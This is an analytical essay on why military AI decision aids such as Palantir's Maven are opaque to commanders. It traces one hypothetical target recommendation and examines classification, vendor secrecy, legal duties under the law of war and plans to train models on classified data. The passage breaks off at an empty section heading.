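# Four sources of opacity in military AI: classification, vendor secrecy, lack of technical training and model complexity

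## What military AI decision aids do and what it means for one to be opaque

A military decision aid is an AI system that gives commanders and their staff assessments, target nominations, plans or pictures of the battlefield, but leaves the decision to a human. Such aids are often opaque, meaning that the person who acts on the output cannot explain how the system produced it. The state may have classified the data or the sources, the vendor may keep the model secret, the users may lack the technical training to follow an explanation, or the model may be too complex for anyone to understand. People use the term "black box" for all four problems, although a security clearance helps only with classification, and a statistics course helps only when users lack training.

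Definitions of a decision aid differ slightly. An article on the military website Wavell Room includes any AI tool that displays, synthesises or analyses data to help people decide in war, whether or not it recommends anything. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, defines the tools by the recommendations they generate. The wider definition is safer, because a map that omits a building can influence a commander as much as a list that ranks the building first.

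A decision aid differs from an autonomous weapon because a human makes the decision, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, does not cover decision aids. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this exclusion to a flawed presumption that a tool which only advises leaves human judgement intact. In their view, the system has already shaped the choice before the human makes it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the United Nations in 2025 that the law of war binds the humans who use a system, not the system itself, and that such tools must support human decisions and never replace them. The commander is therefore responsible for a strike even when it was based partly on a machine's output.

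The best documented decision aid is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American combatant command has it, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports figures that Pentagon officials gave at a conference in September. They said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, and that 13,000 targets were struck with its help in 38 days of the war with Iran, which is roughly 340 a day. The target count does not show how many of those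 targets an AI model found first, or how often an analyst rejected what a model proposed.

Military AI decision aids do more than find targets. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the Pentagon and other security agencies used its language model Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). By June, developers were working on software agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

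Sources disagree about whether all this makes targeting better. The fullest public account of Maven, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. It cites a series of exercises in 2023–2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000. CSIS presents this as a measure of productivity and does not say how often the targets were the right ones. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

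Shabibi opens with the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. During the raid, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The American military rejected his claim. The commander based the decision to attack on a machine's detection, so anyone judging that decision has to ask what the commander knew about the detection at the time.

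### One output from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a joint commander, an officer in charge of forces from several services, is looking at a target list on a screen. The seventh entry is a warehouse at the edge of a port town, labelled "probable missile store" and given a score of 0.91. The commander has to decide whether to strike it.

The line on the screen began as material that sensors and people gathered about the port: satellite photographs, drone footage of lorries arriving at night and an intercepted telephone call. Real systems use far more sources. CSIS reports that the American command for the Middle East's version of Maven drew on 179 in 2024, and that the number has grown considerably since. Much of this material is secret, and a clearance alone does not give access to it. Whoever controls the information must also judge that the reader's duties require it, a condition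 known as "need to know", so even a general with the highest clearance can be refused. Our commander may therefore see the words "probable missile store" and never learn about the telephone call.

Engineers trained the model long before anyone photographed the warehouse. An ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote, such as "flag every building with a roof longer than forty metres and a guarded gate", but a learned model's behaviour depends on internal numbers called weights, and large models have billions of them. To set the weights, engineers collect training data, here pictures in which people have marked which buildings held missiles and which held grain or furniture. The model produces an answer for each picture, and a procedure measures how far that answer is from the correct one, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After very many rounds, the engineers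 fix the weights and ship the model. Nobody writes down what a missile store looks like during this process, so the program contains no description of one that an officer could read.

Several organisations may have done this training, under different conditions. A Pentagon official explained at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so that training has to run on secure government computers. Companies first train language models elsewhere, on web text, books and computer code. A single entry on the commander's list can depend on products from several organisations. In the arrangement CSIS describes, a government mapping and imagery agency produced the models that detect objects in images, Palantir supplied the platform, and Anthropic supplied the language model inside it.

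The model then processes new inputs. It passes frames from a drone over the port through its fixed weights and produces a label and a number, here 0.91. These frames are not part of the training data, which may not have included any pictures of this warehouse, this town or any port in winter. In Maven, according to CSIS, the user's screen shows a yellow box around each object that a model has detected. Whether anyone can read 0.91 as a 91 per cent chance that there are missiles in the building depends on how the developers tested the scores.

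An interface gathers the results and puts them in order. Human analysts confirm or reject the labels, and other software can rank the aircraft or missiles available for a strike by flight time, distance and fuel. The designer decides what else the interface shows. Rosen and Anderson-Samways outline a system that ranks targets and shows a confidence level, the sourcing and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians for each one. The commander in the warehouse case sees only a rank, a label and a score.

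Finally, staff officers brief the commander on the list in a few minutes. They report that number seven is a probable missile store, with high confidence. An analyst may have noted two days earlier that the newest satellite photograph was eleven days old, but the commander does not hear of it if the note did not fit on the slide.

### Opaque to whom, and when

The standard definition of opacity comes from a paper in the philosophy of science, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008), which defines it as a relation between a process, a person and a time. A process P is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of the epistemically relevant elements of P. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it matters to whether one is justified in believing the result. Not knowing one such element is enough to make the process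 opaque to X. Humphreys adds a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where X could not possibly know all the relevant elements because of the kind of being X is, as when a simulation is too large for any human to check each step.

In the warehouse example, the commander does not know at nine o'clock how old the photograph is, so the process is opaque to the commander in that respect. At ten past nine an intelligence officer mentions that the photograph is eleven days old, and the commander now knows, although nothing in the software has changed. An engineer who helped to build the detector knows which pictures it was trained on, how the testers arrived at its error rates, and that it tends to score long sheds beside railway lines too high. The step from picture to score is therefore fairly clear to the engineer, though opaque to the commander. This is why it helps to treat opacity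 as a relation between a person and a system. Müller (2025) also does so in *Deep opacity in AI*, where a system can be opaque to its user but not to its programmer. The engineer also lacks information that others have, having never heard of the telephone call, while an analyst who has read the transcript may not know about the detector's problem with sheds.

"Fairly clear" needs a defence, since the engineer has not followed the millions of multiplications that turned the picture into 0.91. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) presses Humphreys on whether each such step is a relevant element. If the elements are large, such as whole stages of a computation, they seem relevant, but a competent person can know them and the process is no longer opaque. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Humphreys says only that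 relevance depends on the kind of process. Beisbart replies that it depends on what somebody is trying to find out, but warns against leaving it to each person's interests, because a process would then be transparent to anyone who did not care how it worked. Beisbart proposes that a process is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

In a headquarters, the aim of the inquiry is fixed, because the commander must decide whether to rely on the output. Opacity here means that a person does not know, at a given time, something about the system that bears on whether to rely on its output. The age of the photograph and the engineer's discovery about sheds both count, while a single multiplication almost never does. Beisbart's indifferent observer is not a problem for this definition, since a commander who never thinks to ask about the photograph is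 still missing something that matters. "The system" includes the sources that feed it and the tests behind it, so it is broader than the run of a simulation program. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel divides the computational part further into the algorithm, its realisation in code and its run on particular hardware and data.

Opacity is not always a fault. Officers rely on radar without knowing the physics, and Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of an instrument needs to know what happens between input and output. A good record can substitute for an understanding of the mechanism. But the record then becomes a relevant element itself, and a commander who doesn't know how the detector performed on similar buildings can't easily justify relying on it the way officers rely on radar. According to Müller, people who complain of opacity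 want the humans who use the machine to be able to explain their own decisions, and don't expect the machine to explain its reasoning. If the warehouse turns out to have held furniture, somebody will ask the commander why it looked like a target, and the detector's score of 0.91 would explain little.

### Why count four sources

Humphreys' definition leaves open why a person lacks the missing knowledge. The best-known answer is a typology by Jenna Burrell, in the 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"*, which dealt with civilian systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity:

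- corporate or state secrecy, where an institution deliberately keeps the workings of its algorithm to itself;
- technical illiteracy, where reading and writing code is a specialist skill that most people do not have;
- a mismatch between the way machine learning optimises over a great many dimensions at once and the way human beings reason.

The mismatch is the least familiar of these. A photograph of a thousand by a thousand pixels gives a model at least a million numbers, and the weights combine them all. A human analyst who calls the warehouse a missile store gives a handful of reasons, such as the lorries at night and the new fence. The model's computation may not break down into a few such reasons. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticises Burrell for never defining opacity itself, and treats the mismatch as a variant of opacity as Humphreys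 defines it. The two works fit together well enough, since Humphreys defines opacity and Burrell identifies its causes.

In Burrell's cases, unlike the warehouse example, the people who don't know how a system reached its result are usually outsiders. A credit applicant usually doesn't know the reasons for a score, but the lender could often find them out. A mail company hides its filter from spammers so that they can't write messages that get past it. In a headquarters, the person who lacks the explanation is the system's user, who may be on the same side as everyone keeping the secret. The intelligence service keeps the telephone intercept secret from the enemy, and the same rule prevents its own side's commander from seeing it.

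Burrell's category of secrecy is therefore more useful when split into two sources, classification and vendor secrecy. The state owns the classified intercept. In the United States, its power to restrict the intercept rests mainly on a presidential executive order, and authorized officials can lift the restriction by declassifying the material or giving one more person access. The vendor owns the weights and the training methods. It protects them through trade-secret law and its contracts, and it can disclose them voluntarily or when a contract or court requires it. A top-secret clearance doesn't give the commander a right to see the company's training data, and the company's chief executive can't release the intercept, which the company may never have held.

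Events around Maven show that vendors control some information and the government controls the rest. CSIS based part of its account on unpublished Palantir documentation, which it saw without anything being declassified. The Pentagon opened a second review of the 2019 strike in Syria but, Shabibi reports, never released the results, and no vendor could have released them. When the Pentagon wanted different terms for Claude in 2026, it had to negotiate. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on use, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. DefenseScoop later reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. The dispute was about permitted uses, not secrecy, but it shows that the state can bargain with a supplier, threaten it or leave it, and may also be able to compel it. According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened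 to force the removal of the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry.

The owners of classified information and of trade secrets would grant access, if at all, through different procedures and for different reasons, so a commander who hears only that the details are "restricted" does not know which of them to ask. Burrell's single category for both kinds of secrecy still has some merit. Either kind denies the commander the information, and both can cover the same object, as when a company trains a model on classified images and then treats the weights as its own trade secret. In that case, both owners have to agree before anyone else may examine the model.

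## Five kinds of understanding a commander may need

A commander who finds the right office still has to know what to ask. "How does it work?" is too vague, because an honest answer could cover the photographs, the training, the general rule, the program code or what the computers did this morning, and an answer about one can leave the commander ignorant of the others. A commander may need five kinds of understanding, each of which answers a different question about the warehouse.

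| Kind | What the person knows | A question about the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Source knowledge | What information an output rests on, where it came from and how old it is | How old is the imagery, and does anything besides imagery point to missiles? |
| Design knowledge | What engineers trained the system on and for, how they tested it and what they have changed since | Has anyone tested the detector on port warehouses in winter? |
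| Functional transparency | The general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs | Why this warehouse and not the next one? |
| Structural transparency | How the code and weights carry out that rule | Which parts of the program turn a picture of a fence into a higher score? |
| Run transparency | What happened on one particular occasion, with its actual inputs and hardware | Did all the drone frames arrive intact before the model produced 0.91? |

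The three transparencies come from Creel. The question "Why this warehouse and not the next one?" is about a general rule, even though it mentions only two buildings, because a full answer would give the rule and show that the buildings fall on different sides of it. Creel also accepts a partial answer, such as a short list of the features that mattered most in one decision, which for the warehouse might be "fence, lorries, long roof". This list omits most of the rule, but an analyst can challenge it.

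### Creel's case for independence

Creel argues that a person can have any of the three transparencies without the other two. In one example, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, computed the same model with two standard software packages. They had functional transparency because they knew which model the packages were supposed to compute, but they did not know how the code computed it. When they compared the results, they found coding errors, including some in numerical integration that nobody in the field had noticed. Someone who knows both the model and the code can still miss what happened in a particular run. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, even when the program is correct.

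The independence is less convincing in the other direction, because Creel defines structural transparency as knowing how code realises an algorithm, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that without knowing the algorithm. Creel's best counterexample is a small neural network, a learned model built from many simple connected units. A patient person could trace a picture through every unit and still not know why the network labels it correctly. But Creel argues elsewhere that such tracing is too shallow to count as structural transparency. The distinction still matters in practice, because the commander could not learn from a complete log of the detector's arithmetic why the warehouse outscored its neighbour, or confirm from a correct statement of the rule that the software had followed it.

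Creel deliberately leaves out opacity caused by governments and companies that conceal information, or by users who cannot understand what they receive. The analysis covers only what puzzles skilled people who already have access. In a headquarters, the two omitted causes account for much of the trouble, so the list also needs source knowledge and design knowledge.

Adding source knowledge and design knowledge means narrowing Creel's term "run transparency", which covers some of the same ground in the original paper. One of Creel's examples is the risk scores that courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. The scores draw on past arrests, and police arrest some groups more often than others for the same crimes, so a person needs to know how the data came about to see the bias. In another example, Google researchers generated pictures of what an image network associated with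 the word "dumbbell" and found arms attached to the weights, perhaps because every dumbbell in the training pictures had an arm holding it. Creel counts both discoveries as gains in run transparency. Here the first belongs to source knowledge and the second to design knowledge, because in military systems different people have each kind of knowledge. The technician who can confirm that every drone frame arrived may know nothing about the intercept or the training pictures.

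### What each kind is for

Each of the five can help someone detect different errors. Run transparency would show that half the drone frames were missing. Source knowledge guards against mistakes that begin outside the software. Wolf (2025) notes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because the attackers had mistaken it for a different building, not because anyone had judged the embassy a lawful target. If the coordinates on the commander's list belong to the grain store next door, even a perfect account of the detector will not reveal the mistake. Structural transparency mainly helps the engineers who have to find and repair faults in the program.

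Design knowledge lets people judge whether the current case resembles the test cases. If the detector was right about nine in ten inland depots photographed in summer, that is only weak evidence of how it would perform on a port in winter. Wolf gives a more troubling example, in which engineers train a system on data where most of the targets belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. The system may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of a target. If a force then uses it where the civilians belong to the first group, the system will tend to mistake them for targets, and an operator who does not know about the training data has no particular reason to expect this.

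An analyst needs some functional transparency to contest a recommendation. Wolf distinguishes the features that make something a lawful target from proxy features, which tend to accompany them. The warehouse is a lawful target if it stores missiles. The roof hides the contents, so the detector has to rely on proxies such as the fence and the lorries. An analyst who knows that a ferry unloads furniture after dark may accept that lorries come at night but reject the inference that the warehouse stores missiles. Buijsman (2026) argues more generally in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that people can dispute the reasoning behind a decision while agreeing on the facts, but only if they know the reasoning. If the score came mainly from the length of the roof, the analyst would need an objection other than the ferry.

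A commander may need less knowledge of the model than one would expect to justify a decision afterwards. Buijsman argues that people can explain a decision that an opaque system helped them reach if they have independent grounds for it. In one example, a hospital system suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctors then explain their diagnosis by the test results and need not mention the software. A headquarters could use the detector in the same way. The score of 0.91 would be a reason to send another drone, and if the drone filmed crews carrying missile tubes into the building, the commander could justify the strike with the film. Without a second look, the commander would need the test record and the log of the run to defend the score itself. Sending a drone to the seventh building on the list still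 doesn't check the buildings that the system left off.

### The legal argument from foreseeability

The most direct argument that a military must have such understanding comes from the law of war. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that the law never mentions opaque AI but imposes duties that nobody can fulfil without foreseeing what a system will do and explaining what it did. Their reasoning runs as follows:

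1. Before a state adopts a weapon, it must satisfy itself that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians in the setting where troops will use it. The law prohibits weapons that cannot.
2. Before each attack, the people planning it must direct it at a military objective, take feasible precautions, and call it off if the civilian harm they expect is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. They can only expect and anticipate what they can foresee.
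3. After a violation, the state must find the cause, prevent a repetition and, in the gravest cases, put those responsible on trial. This requires an explanation of the failure, and criminal courts do not usually punish people for results they could not have foreseen.
4. A fully opaque system gives its users neither the foresight nor the explanation.
5. A state that uses such a system may therefore be unable to meet its obligations, and so may breach them.

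The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Kwik and Van Engers support it by pointing out that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so testing cannot guarantee that the system will behave in the field as it did in trials. That is true, but a good test record still gives a commander some foresight. Armies have long judged shells and missiles by how far they tend to stray, and Kwik and Van Engers accept that the law has never required a weapon to be accurate every time. Their conclusion is secure only for systems that offer no interpretability at all, and it is debatable how many military systems are that opaque.

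A later chapter by the same pair, *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), takes a more usable position. It holds that the law sets minimums for both performance and explainability, and that once a system meets both, performance should take priority. On that view, a state could not use excellent accuracy to excuse a complete absence of explanation, but it would have no duty to give up accuracy for a fuller explanation than the minimum.

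### Does the argument cover decision aids?

Kwik and Van Engers wrote about physical weapons and set aside purely digital systems that support decisions. The commander's target list comes from such a system, so each of their premises needs to be checked again for this case. Others have neglected these systems too, and *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* urges regulators and militaries to look beyond autonomous weapons to the risks of decision aids.

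The duty to investigate also applies when AI is involved, because it arises from the violation, regardless of the equipment used. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE warns that AI systems that cannot give a comprehensible explanation might hinder investigations of military incidents.

The duties before an attack also apply when a commander uses a decision aid, and Wolf argues this most fully. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The duty binds people, whatever tools they use. Wolf argues that it covers every stage at which a decision aid could turn a civilian building into a target: deciding which kinds of object are lawful targets, choosing a method and the features to look for, labelling individual buildings, and locating the chosen one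 on the ground. Otherwise a force could study a factory carefully, bomb a similar-looking one from high altitude and still have complied. Wolf's reading is persuasive because a rule with that gap would hardly protect anyone.

Wolf takes "feasible" to mean that a state may weigh the civilians a precaution would spare against its military disadvantages, such as delay. Halving the error rate would spare many people if two in every ten proposed targets are civilian, but it might not be worth a long delay if only one in a hundred is. This comparison requires measuring the error rate, so Wolf lists that measurement as the first precaution. Wolf also doubts that an operator would have time to retrace how the system reached a proposal. The operator could more realistically ask whether the proposal looks right, or check some feature that the system did not use.

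The duty to vet a weapon before adopting it is harder to apply to software that produces a list, because such software is not obviously a weapon. But Wolf suggests that using a method with an extremely high rate of false alarms may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the human operators fail to correct them.

A decision aid also changes what the commander has to foresee. With an autonomous weapon, the uncertainty is about what the machine will do after launch. In the warehouse example, the bomb is ordinary and its effects are fairly predictable, but the commander is uncertain what the building contains. Staff can reduce that uncertainty with evidence independent of the model. Opacity alone therefore does not make a decision aid unlawful. The breach is the omission of a feasible check that would have caught the error, and an explanation is one of several such checks. The argument still applies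 to decision aids, but there it supports requiring source knowledge and design knowledge more clearly than it supports requiring an account of the model's reasoning.

### The objection that commanders need far less

Opinions differ on how much of this understanding to require. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to require predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in all military AI systems. Wood's *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) argues that explainability mostly serves the people who design systems and investigate their faults, and matters far less to those who use them. A soldier with a missile that homes in on radar signals needs to know when it will and won't work, and can learn that in training without learning why. Wood compares systems that really are opaque to animals in combat roles,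 since a handler can work well with a dog whose behaviour nobody can fully explain. Wood adds that an explanation may do harm by making a system seem less prone to mistakes than it is.

Wood is right that a commander deciding on a strike doesn't need structural transparency, such as knowing which weights respond to fences. The comparison with animals is weaker for a target list, because handlers learn to predict a dog by watching it succeed and fail. A commander who strikes the warehouse may never find out what was inside, and the vendor may replace the model before anyone has learned to predict it. The commander then has to rely on what the people who tested the system learned. This is design knowledge, and Wood's own standard of reliable prediction depends on it.

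Some philosophers of medicine go further than Wood and hold that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation at all. Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. In one experiment Buijsman cites, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They scored 53.9 per cent with its help and 55.5 per cent without it, largely because they kept their first answer in 72 per cent of the cases where the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters judged job applicants, and those given the more accurate of two systems did worse because they put in less effort. Neither experiment involved choosing targets, but staff at a headquarters could make either mistake.

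These results show that accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman concedes that the common kinds of explanation have brought little or no improvement in experiments, but thinks current methods fail to give people any real understanding, so the trials are weak evidence about what real understanding would do. Buijsman may be right, and a few studies did reduce overreliance with explanations designed to make an answer easy to check. Still, the evidence favours asking for a reason that an analyst can test against the photographs rather than a full account of the rule. It does not justify leaving out the age of the imagery or the limits of the tests.

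### What the commander must know and what the organisation must know

Much of the disagreement eases once the question is who has to understand the system. Kwik and Van Engers want most of the work of interpretation done during design and testing, because nobody can realistically audit an algorithm when lives are at stake. In their view, the commander needs a "reasonable understanding" of how the system will behave in the situation at hand. A technical adviser might add to that understanding, but most of it has to come from earlier stages, as restrictions and warnings about known weaknesses. They cite the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A main cause was too little effort to find the system's weaknesses during design, which left the operators unaware of them. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, likewise divides the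 work of complying with the law among developers, the officials who acquire and evaluate a system, commanders and operators.

In the warehouse case, the commander should know personally that the newest satellite photograph is eleven days old, whether any evidence besides imagery supports the label, whether testers tried the system on buildings of this kind, and which failures they found. The commander should also have a reason for the label that an analyst can check. The JUSTICE article similarly calls for a functional understanding of which data feed the system, how it weights them and where they are vulnerable, which commanders could acquire through simulations. The weighting requirement may be unrealistic for a large learned model, since its own engineers might not be able to explain how it weights the data.

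Other knowledge can stay with specialists, as long as someone has it. Engineers need the code and the logs, and testers need the detailed results. Someone also has to understand the cut-off above which a building is listed as a target. In Wolf's invented example, 99 per cent of objects that show every listed feature are real targets, but half of all real targets lack at least one feature. If a force accepts objects with nine-tenths of the features, it finds more real targets but also mislabels more civilian objects. The commander need not do this calculation, but whoever sets the cut-off must do it and be able to defend the choice later.

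When knowledge is divided in this way, each person may assume that somebody else has checked. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide and must answer for recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". It adds that Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but not yet an operational standard. Knowledge elsewhere in the organisation can stand in for the commander's own only if it arrives in time and in a form the commander can use. The engineer who found that the detector scores long sheds beside railway lines too high does not have to explain the weights. A standing instruction would be enough, such as one requiring staff to find a second, independent source before they nominate such a building. But the engineer's discovery does not help a commander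 looking at a warehouse beside the port railway if the instruction never reaches the headquarters.

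## Classified training data and sources

Classification deliberately keeps information from people, many of them on the same side, whereas the engineer's warning about long sheds might fail to reach headquarters because somebody forgot to send it. There are good reasons for this secrecy. For example, an enemy who discovers that a telephone is tapped will stop using it. But secrecy also divides what a military knows about one building among people who are not free to share it with each other.

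### How secrecy divides a military

American rules classify information as "secret" if its disclosure would do serious damage to national security, and as "top secret" if the damage would be exceptionally grave. A clearance means that the government considers a person trustworthy enough for information up to a given grade, but the person may read only the documents for which they have a need to know. Both requirements also apply to company employees. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that went to the full Senate in May, defines cleared industry personnel as people with a clearance and "a demonstrated need to know".

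The most sensitive sources are further protected by compartments, each a body of information with its own code word and list of readers. Officers are added to the list individually, after a briefing and a signature, and a top-secret clearance does not automatically give them access. Special access programmes protect sensitive military projects in much the same way.

Allies come under separate rules. The agency that produces a document marks which foreign governments, if any, may receive it. An allied general with a clearance still cannot receive the document if the marking leaves out the general's country. Sharing information that came from a third country usually requires that country's consent.

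### Three commanders and one warehouse

Suppose the intercepted telephone call about the warehouse belongs to a compartment with the code word LANTERN. In the call, two men discussed "the long crates" at that address. A drone filmed the warehouse because the listening service had passed the address to the people who direct the drones.

The joint commander has a top-secret clearance but is not on the LANTERN list. The commander can open the satellite photograph, see that it is eleven days old, and watch the drone footage. The call does not appear on the screen, so the commander does not know to ask for it and may misjudge what the score means.

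The commander would see the same score of 0.91 whether the drone scanned the whole port or examined one building on a tip, but the chance that the building held missiles could be very different. Suppose that one of the port's 400 buildings stores missiles, and that the detector gives a high score to that building and, by mistake, to one in a hundred of the others. A scan of the whole port would flag about five buildings, only one of which would hold missiles. If the drone instead examined a single building because of a tip that is right half the time, a high score would make it about 99 per cent likely that the building held missiles.

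Knowing about the call could also make the commander more cautious. Anyone who read the transcript would notice that neither man mentions missiles, and might wonder how common long crates are in a port.

A coalition commander whose country's aircraft would fly the strike may see even less. The photograph would reveal how sharp the satellite's pictures are, so the satellite's owner may release only coordinates. Many of America's allies have ratified the First Additional Protocol, but the United States has not. This commander may therefore be bound by the treaty duty to verify targets that Wolf analyses, yet have the poorest means of fulfilling it. The ally may also be withholding something useful from the Americans, such as the existence of an agent at the port.

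Only the state that owns the intercept can release it to the coalition commander. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes internal transparency, which concerns what a military's own operators know about its systems, from external transparency towards other states, and finds it unclear how far states will extend the latter, even to allies. Existing access can also be restricted for political reasons. The Senate bill would expand intelligence sharing, including satellite imagery, with the countries that normalised relations with Israel under the Abraham Accords. But it would restrict all of a country's access under that arrangement if the country had any intelligence, defence or technology-sharing relationship with an adversary. An officer in such a coalition could lose access to the evidence for a target because their country shared technology with an adversary, even if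 that technology had nothing to do with the port.

The third commander is on every list and therefore reads the transcript, learns why the drone went to the warehouse, and can ask the listening service how confident it is in the translation. The legal adviser and the targeting officer may not be on the LANTERN list, so the commander may have nobody in the room to check this information with. The commander knows nearly everything about the sources of this week's evidence, but the transcript does not show whether engineers used earlier LANTERN transcripts to train the model.

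### Reading a secret document and learning from one

Classified material can enter an AI system as an input or as training data, and security clearances are much more useful for inputs. Claude, for some time the only large language model publicly known to operate in the Pentagon's classified settings, received classified material as input. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes the model as sitting "on top" of existing software and turning large amounts of unstructured information into readable intelligence.

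In a common design for such systems, an analyst types a question about the port. The software searches only the files that this analyst may open and gives the model the relevant passages together with the question, without changing the model's weights. It can then print a reference beside each claim in the answer. A reader with the right access can follow the reference to the transcript and catch a claim that the transcript does not support, although the reference shows only that the model received the document, not that the model relied on it.

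Training on a transcript slightly changes many of the model's weights, as does training on each of perhaps millions of other documents. Together these changes affect how the model tends to answer, but nobody can identify the contributing documents by inspecting the weights. A commander with full clearance could open any file in the training set and still not know which ones led the model to output "probable missile store". A complete list of the files would only narrow down which ones could have influenced the output.

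When a model retrieves documents, software can check a user's permissions each time it fetches one. That check isn't possible for documents the model was trained on, because nothing is fetched, and everyone who uses the model draws on whatever it learned from them.

### The American plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. An extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* attributes the news to an American defence official who spoke on background. The official expected such training to make models more accurate at certain tasks. It could also embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on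 classified data*, the news was the first known sign that makers of large language models might train them directly on classified data. Earlier contracts had covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data.

The proposed arrangement would place a copy of a company's model and the classified data together in a secure data centre accredited for classified government projects. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the appropriate clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon planned to test how well the models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

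This arrangement protects the data, but the people who best understand how the model learns would mostly not see the data it learned from. If the model began to label every building with long crates as a missile store, an engineer would normally start by looking through the training examples. Here the engineer might first need a clearance, or would have to describe the problem to a government employee who could look.

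The plan also raises a problem of access within the department. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* reports that Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, worried that one model might serve the whole department and give people information their clearances did not cover. He was less worried about secrets reaching the public, because the models would be for military use only. For example, an officer outside LANTERN might ask which buildings at the port deserved attention and receive the address of the warehouse, which the model had picked up from old transcripts. The officer would not know that the address was secret or where it came from.

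The Pentagon could restrict each model to people cleared for all of its training data, but then few people could use the most knowledgeable models. It could train a separate version for each compartment, but this would be expensive and lose the advantage of combining sources. Or it could filter the answers, but the filter would have to detect paraphrased secrets. Documents that are harmless individually can also become sensitive when combined. Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, describes this "aggregate" effect for declassified papers in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), and a model trained on thousands of reports seems well suited to producing it. Companies already sell ways to keep unauthorised users out of commercial models. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of the AI platform Ask Sage, put the market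 for secure government AI infrastructure at about $2 billion in an interview with Fortune (2026).

Most of the public news since March, including the developments described here, has been about where models run, not about training them on classified data. In May, eight companies agreed to deploy their systems on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks, although DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorisation yet (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work, and all of Maven, off Anthropic's models. The government-tuned models that officials described to Vincent run on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified portal. Later that month, a senior official announced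 that the most advanced commercial models would also go into special access programmes (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Contracts from July 2025 allowed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to receive military test datasets and briefings on missions and threats, with "iterative refinement" of their models as one aim. A February 2026 amendment provided for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. These arrangements bring the companies closer to classified work than a simple software sale would, but briefing engineers is different from supplying data to train a model.

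There is no public confirmation that the Pentagon has trained a large language model on classified data. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because the training would use secret material in a closed building. A commander who uses Maven might not know whether such training has happened.

### What can restore the missing knowledge

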